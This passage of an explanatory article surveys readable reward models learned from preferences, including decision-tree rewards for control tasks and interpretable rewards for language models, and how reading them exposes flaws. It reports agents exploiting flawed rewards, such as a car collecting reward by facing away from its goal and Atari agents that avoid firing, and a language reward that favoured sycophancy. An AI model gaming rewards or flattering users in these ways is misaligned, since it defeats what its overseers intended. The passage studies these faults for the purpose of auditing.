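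A negative ratio, like the neural model's on Chase, means that the agent did better by the true reward than an agent trained on the true reward itself. This can happen because the planner tries a limited number of action sequences at each step and looks only ten steps ahead, so it can miss good options. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may guide the planner better, which researchers call shaping, and note that others had seen the same effect. So a ratio of 0 isn't the best possible result, only as good as this planner manages with the true reward.

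### Does the price fall for more complicated rewards?

The gap between trees and neural models shrinks from Follow to Chase to Land. Bewley and colleagues suggest this is because the true reward becomes more complex and less linear in that order. This is plausible because trees approximate smooth rewards poorly but can represent a sudden penalty at an altitude of 50 with a single test.

Three tasks are too few to establish this, and Bewley and colleagues say that further experiments would be needed. A random ordering of the three gaps would match the predicted order a sixth of the time. The tasks also differ in other ways, including how the second aircraft moves and whether episodes can end early.

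It isn't clear that Land is less linear than Chase. Eleven of Land's fifteen terms are linear in the features, and the other four are sudden penalties of at most 10. Chase has only four terms, but one is a penalty of 100 for flying too low and another changes direction at a distance of 20. Land has more jumps, but Chase is less linear if judged by their size. Follow is entirely linear, so comparing it with the other two is more reliable. A better test would keep the flying task the same and change only the formula for the true reward.

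### Better predictions, worse agents

On Follow and Land, the revised trees predicted more of the preferences correctly than the neural models did, yet agents trained with the trees performed worse. Part of the explanation is that the models were scored on the same preferences they had learned from. The revised trees are built to minimise the number of wrongly predicted preferences, while the neural models minimise a measure based on probabilities. When Bewley and colleagues compared the models on 200 separate trajectories of mixed quality, the neural models followed the true reward about as well as the revised trees, or slightly better.

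A reward function can rank trajectories correctly and still be a poor guide for training an agent. Suppose a tree for Follow gives 1 for every step within 50 units of the other aircraft and 0 for every step further away. If the better trajectories in the data always spend more steps within 50 units, the tree gets every preference right. But an agent at a distance of 49 gains nothing by closing to 10, even though the true reward would rise by 39 per step. A neural model might get a few preferences wrong and still reward the agent for coming closer.

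An appendix to the 2022 version of the study compares all 30 learned rewards for each task. Rewards whose rankings were further from the true ranking tended to produce worse agents, but there were exceptions. Accuracy on preference labels is therefore not enough to choose between reward models, and it's worth training an agent on each candidate.

### Fewer labels and wrong labels

The main results assume an oracle that never makes mistakes. Bewley and colleagues also tested learning with less data and with labelling errors, running each condition five times. Cutting either the labels or the trajectories to a quarter caused no major drop in performance, and using more than 1,000 labels or 200 trajectories helped little. The oracle could get about 20% of preferences wrong before performance fell significantly on any task. Neural models were similarly robust and usually performed better than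 the trees, but the gap tended to narrow as conditions got harder.

The oracle's mistakes were probably less harmful than a person's would be. They followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so they were random and fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label matters little. People can make the same mistake repeatedly. Bewley and colleagues did test one consistent bias, an oracle that gives less weight to earlier steps, and the models still performed well. But they didn't use any human labels in the aircraft study, so nobody has measured how much accuracy is lost by using a tree when the preferences come from people, as intended. In his 2024 thesis, Bewley still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

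### What the price buys

The trees are less accurate, but a person can inspect them to see what the agent is working towards. Bewley and colleagues demonstrate this with a 17-leaf tree, the best of their ten revised trees for Chase. They know the true reward, so they can check the tree against it.

The tree uses all four variables in the true reward, and their effects are broadly in the right direction. For example, a smaller line-of-sight error leads to a higher reward. The tree also includes the altitude limit of 50 and assigns a low reward below it, which explains why the agent so rarely flew too low.

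No test uses the ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so the distance tests don't distinguish 20 units from 40 or from a near-collision. Bewley and colleagues think there may have been too few preferences between trajectories that differed in this way, and that a smarter choice of pairs might help.

The tree also contains variables that the true reward doesn't use, such as closing speed. This is a sign of causal confusion, but it may not be harmful here. A penalty for moving away from the target could be useful shaping, and the agent trained on this tree scored slightly better than one trained on the true reward.

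Across all steps in the 200 trajectories, the tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true ones. Some leaves matched less well. One contains mostly good steps and a few very bad ones, and another test for altitude might have separated them. Another contains a single step, at a distance of more than 73 from the target. Its reward is high only because the step comes from the eighth-best trajectory in the data and every step in a trajectory gets equal credit.

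The tree can also explain the score of a single flight. In one of the rare trajectories that broke the altitude limit, the reward rose over the first 16 steps as the agent closed to a distance of between 43.3 and 73 units, then dropped sharply when its altitude fell below 50. Bewley and colleagues explain this in a few lines of text, listing the tree's tests behind each change, and suggest a trainee pilot could use such a report.

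Finally, a reader can trace a reward back to the preferences behind it. To find out why flying too low gets such a low reward, Bewley and colleagues looked up the steps in the low-altitude leaf and found 30, from four trajectories. They then found 49 preferences that compared one of these four with a trajectory that visited the neighbouring leaf, on the safe side of the altitude limit. In all 49, the oracle preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf, even when that trajectory was poor overall. But all 49 depend on the same four low-altitude trajectories, which may have had other faults in common.

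## Auditing a learned reward by reading it

Auditing a learned reward means checking whether it rewards what people wanted or something that was only correlated with it. Preference labels are often consistent with both. If every good trajectory in the data shares some irrelevant behavior, a reward for that behavior predicts the labels just as well as a reward for whatever made the trajectories good. This problem is called causal confusion, and it probably caused the survey's failures on FoodLava and RoboCar. Researchers usually discover it in a neural reward model by training an agent and watching what it does, but they can look for it in a tree before training the agent.

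### A car that faces away from its goal

The clearest example is RoboCar, where Bewley and Lecue read the tree learned from the survey's labels to find out why some cars did not move towards the goal.

The tree's first two tests sensibly give the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84. Further away, the tree penalises the car for leaving a corridor around its starting line (vertical position y between −1.64 and 1.68). Inside the corridor, it rewards the car for facing more than about 125 degrees away from the goal, in either direction. Neither rule belongs in the task, because the true reward depends only on the distance to the goal and contact with obstacles. The goal also moves every episode, so no fixed corridor can be right.

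Both errors come from the pilot agent's trajectories. The car always starts at y = 0 facing right, which makes goals on the right easier to reach, so most successful trajectories went straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. The other error arises because many successful cars first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and spent much of the episode stuck.

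Equal credit turns these patterns into rewards. Suppose the data contain one successful and one failed trajectory of 200 steps each, with shares of 0.02 and −0.02 per step:

| Kind of step | Steps in the success | Steps in the failure | Leaf reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the goal | 100 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Far away, facing away from the goal | 60 | 10 | 0.014 |
| Far away, facing the goal | 40 | 190 | −0.013 |

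With these rewards, the successful trajectory earns a total of 2.34, while a car that stays far from the goal and faces away from it for the whole episode earns 2.86.

The actual agent had a similar problem in the run that Bewley and Lecue examined. Within 50 episodes it learned to avoid the penalised leaves, which kept it in the corridor and limited what it tried later. It reached the goal increasingly often until about episode 700, then less often. Episodes 950 and 975 both rank in the top tenth by learned reward, but the car goes to the goal in only one of them. In the other, the goal is behind the car, which drives straight ahead and collects the reward for facing away. A reader can tell these episodes apart from the leaves visited, but not from the total reward.

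Bewley and Lecue couldn't explain every part of the tree by reading it. A test for touching an obstacle would have penalised collisions directly, and they aren't sure why the algorithm didn't choose one, though they suspect that people were inconsistent about penalising collisions. They also found no explanation for one further test of the car's bearing and attributed it to chance. They read the tree after seeing the agents fail, so the example doesn't show that a reader would have predicted the failure, although a reward for facing away from the goal would be hard to miss.

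The survey's FoodLava tree has the same kind of fault. A leaf with a large positive reward covers the whole upper third of the maze. Most of the pilot's trajectories that reached this region went on to the food, so equal credit rewarded approaching the food as well as reaching it.

In a successful FoodLava run, which used online learning and oracle labels, the edges of the highest-reward leaf were within 0.06 of the food region's true edges. A record of the tree's changes shows that the algorithm split a leaf, merged it again and then split it at a different threshold before it reached this boundary. Online learning probably helped, but the labels also came from an oracle instead of people, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

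Reading the trees also showed, unexpectedly, that none of those learned from human labels contains a test on an action, so these rewards depend only on the state. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, but it suggests that some tasks may not need rewards for actions.

### Asking people for their reasons

Bewley and Lecue suggest more balanced data or online learning as remedies for causal confusion. A newer approach asks people why they preferred one trajectory. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each stated reason into a direction in the space where a neural network represents trajectories. This splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference and, in the stricter version of the method, pushes the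 remainder to be equal for both trajectories.

They tested this on a simulated robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, and the test swapped the colours. When the models learned two tasks from camera images, the standard model judged only 17% of the swapped pairs correctly on the picking task, much worse than guessing, because it had learned to follow the colour. The stricter version with reasons judged 71% correctly. With four training tasks, the standard model scored 53% and the stricter version 96%.

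Reasons didn't help on a pulling task that used a list of numbers as input instead of images, where the stricter version did slightly worse than the standard model (86% against 91%). The experiments also used computer-generated preferences and reasons, whereas people may give incomplete or mistaken ones. Since the reward is still a neural network, an auditor can't read it to check whether the remedy worked.

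### Trees trained by gradient descent

Kalra and Brown wanted reward trees that could also work with images. In their soft trees, a test gives a probability of going left instead of a yes or no:

p = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here x is the input, w and b are learned weights, σ is the logistic curve, and β controls how sharp the test is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. The soft reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by these probabilities.

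Suppose a tree has four leaves. The first test sends a step left with probability 0.9, and the next test sends it left again with probability 0.8, so the leftmost leaf has a probability of 0.72. If this leaf has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the soft reward is 0.72. The hard reward uses only the most likely leaf, so it is 1.

Gradient descent adjusts every test and leaf at once to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. But each test combines all the inputs, so Kalra and Brown have to plot a test to understand it.

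Kalra and Brown's best example is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole while staying on a stretch of track. The true reward is 1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. They generated training data from a cart that moved at random. The pole usually fell long before the cart left the permitted stretch, so the labels contained little information about the cart's position.

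They trained a tree with three tests and four leaves. The plots show that the tests depend mostly on the pole's angle, and none marks the limits of the track. Anyone who knows that the cart has to stay on the track can see this before training an agent. The agents' average scores, out of 200, confirm the problem:

| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start at the edge of the permitted track |
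|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural reward model | 156.3 | 20.7 |

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because the usual test doesn't detect it. The neural reward model has the same fault, so the tree didn't cause it. However, Kalra and Brown had built the bias into the data themselves, so they knew where to look for it.

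They then tried grids in which each cell shows a handwritten digit, whose value is the reward for being there. With four different digits, a tree with three tests was enough. In the plots, one test separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the other two separate the digits within each pair. Agents trained on the tree's hard output earned 95% of the best possible total, compared with 98% for the soft output and 99.5% for a neural reward model. The tree's leaves could take any value between a minimum and a maximum. When the leaves were limited to a fixed list of rewards, agents earned only 72%.

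With all ten digits, the hard output still gave 93%, compared with 98% for the neural model. But this tree had 15 tests, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell exactly how it sorted the digits. They conclude that deeper trees are harder to read.

The last experiments used two Atari video games, Breakout and Beam Rider, with the screen's pixels as input. Each test was now a small neural network. To interpret a test, Kalra and Brown sorted game frames by the probability that the test would send them left, then looked at the frames at both extremes.

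In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded screens with many bricks missing. Kalra and Brown found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships, the tree gave a high reward just before a hit but none during the yellow flash that follows. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish the two events. Agents trained on this tree moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Agents trained on a neural reward model did the same, but with that model Kalra and Brown had no warning before training.

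The readable version performed poorly on these games. Kalra and Brown ran each condition ten times and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the influence of extreme runs. The best hard-output trees scored 16.6 on Breakout and 64.1 on Beam Rider, compared with 48.9 and 254.9 for the neural model. Soft-output trees did better, at 29.3 and 94.9, but still scored well below the neural model. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards change too rarely to guide learning in complex games.

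### Reward models for language

Rewards for language models are harder to read because text doesn't come with variables like distance and altitude. Something has to produce the variables first, and the reward can't be more readable than they are.

In January 2025, Li published a reward model that puts a decision tree on top of a neural network, as part of the open-source project RLHFlow. The network rates each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The tree, at most three tests deep, then uses the differences between two responses' ratings to give the probability that people would prefer the first. The larger version scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, which was the highest score on Li's list at the time. The neural model it was built from scored 94.3, but the new model had also learned from extra human ratings, so the comparison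 doesn't show how much the tree contributed.

A reader can see how the tree combines the ratings, but not how the network produces them. The first test compares how helpful the two responses are, which is close to the question the whole model is supposed to answer. If the network rates responses as more helpful because they sound confident, reading the tree won't reveal the error.

Li's trees are more informative where the ratings come from people. Li asked 34 language models to choose between pairs of responses that people had already rated, then fitted trees to the choices. The trees for human judges and for GPT-4o split first on helpfulness. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, splits first on verbosity, which suggests the model favours long answers. But these trees are post hoc explanations, because they only approximate the models' choices.

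*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its variables from inside the language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. For the paper's largest model, the set has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features. The reward model scored 73.6 on the harder RewardBench 2, above every other model in the paper's comparison, so the readable last step didn't reduce accuracy there.

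Nobody can read 65,000 weights, and the features don't come with names. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from examples of text that activate it. One feature with a negative weight activates on advice about crime and self-harm, which is reassuring. Another, with a positive weight, is labeled "Ethical considerations", but its examples include a routine offer to answer further questions. An auditor who reads only the label would miss that this feature may partly reward politeness.

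A third approach is to write the variables in advance. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings that the same model made with the principles as guidance.

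Gaebler and colleagues tested three models. For one of them, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged the model to agree with users, although the principles discourage this. The researchers saw the error in the weights and replaced the positive weight with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing after a user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, even for kinds of text that weren't in the training data. This example goes further than RoboCar because the researchers found a fault by reading the reward, corrected it and showed that behaviour improved.

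Bewley and Lecue have also worked on language reward models, but by probing them from outside. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start with two responses and the model's preference between them. They use GPT-4o to rewrite each response in 15 ways, such as making it less polite or more harmful, and check which changes reverse the preference.

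In one example, two reward models scored a refusal to reveal who owned a phone number above the other response. The first model's ranking reversed when the refusal was rewritten to be less well-mannered or less assertive, so privacy may have had little effect on its score. The second model's ranking reversed only when the rewrite made the refusal less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues also found a case where disrespectful language raised the reward. Testing rewrites like these works on any reward model, but it finds only the faults that the chosen rewrites expose. On a dataset with long responses, it found reversals for both responses in only a third of the comparisons.

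### The limits of reading

Many serious faults are omissions, which are hard to find by reading. A reader can easily spot a strange rule, like the reward for facing away from the goal, but will notice a missing rule only if they already know what should be there. In CartPole, the reader has to remember the edge of the track, and in the aircraft study's Chase tree, the ideal distance. Gaebler and colleagues similarly warn that any behaviour missing from their list of criteria is outside direct control, and that training may push a model towards it.

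Even a complete list of weights can mislead when the variables come from deep inside a network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two neural reward models into contributions from their internal parts, then swapped each part's activity between a preferred and a rejected response to see how much the score changed. The parts with the largest contributions did not have the largest effects on the score in this test (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). The experiment used conventional reward models, so it doesn't directly test sparse features. A decision tree over measured variables avoids the problem, because changing a variable has exactly the effect that the tree shows.

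A readable reward also doesn't make the policy readable. In the successful FoodLava run, the reward matched the food region almost perfectly, but the agent still occasionally got stuck elsewhere in the maze. An auditor couldn't have predicted where by reading the tree, so an auditor who approves the reward still needs to test the agent.

It also isn't clear how much reading helps someone who didn't build the system. The researchers who read a reward's tree or weights had built that reward model themselves, and in the control tasks they also knew the true reward. Jiang and colleagues studied models that other people had built, as did Nadaf, but they used probing tools instead of a readable reward. A stricter test would give outside readers both sound and faulty rewards, some stored as trees and some as neural networks with the usual probing tools, and count the faults they found before any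 agent was trained. It would also count false alarms, since a variable that looks out of place can be harmless or even useful, as closing speed may be in the Chase tree.
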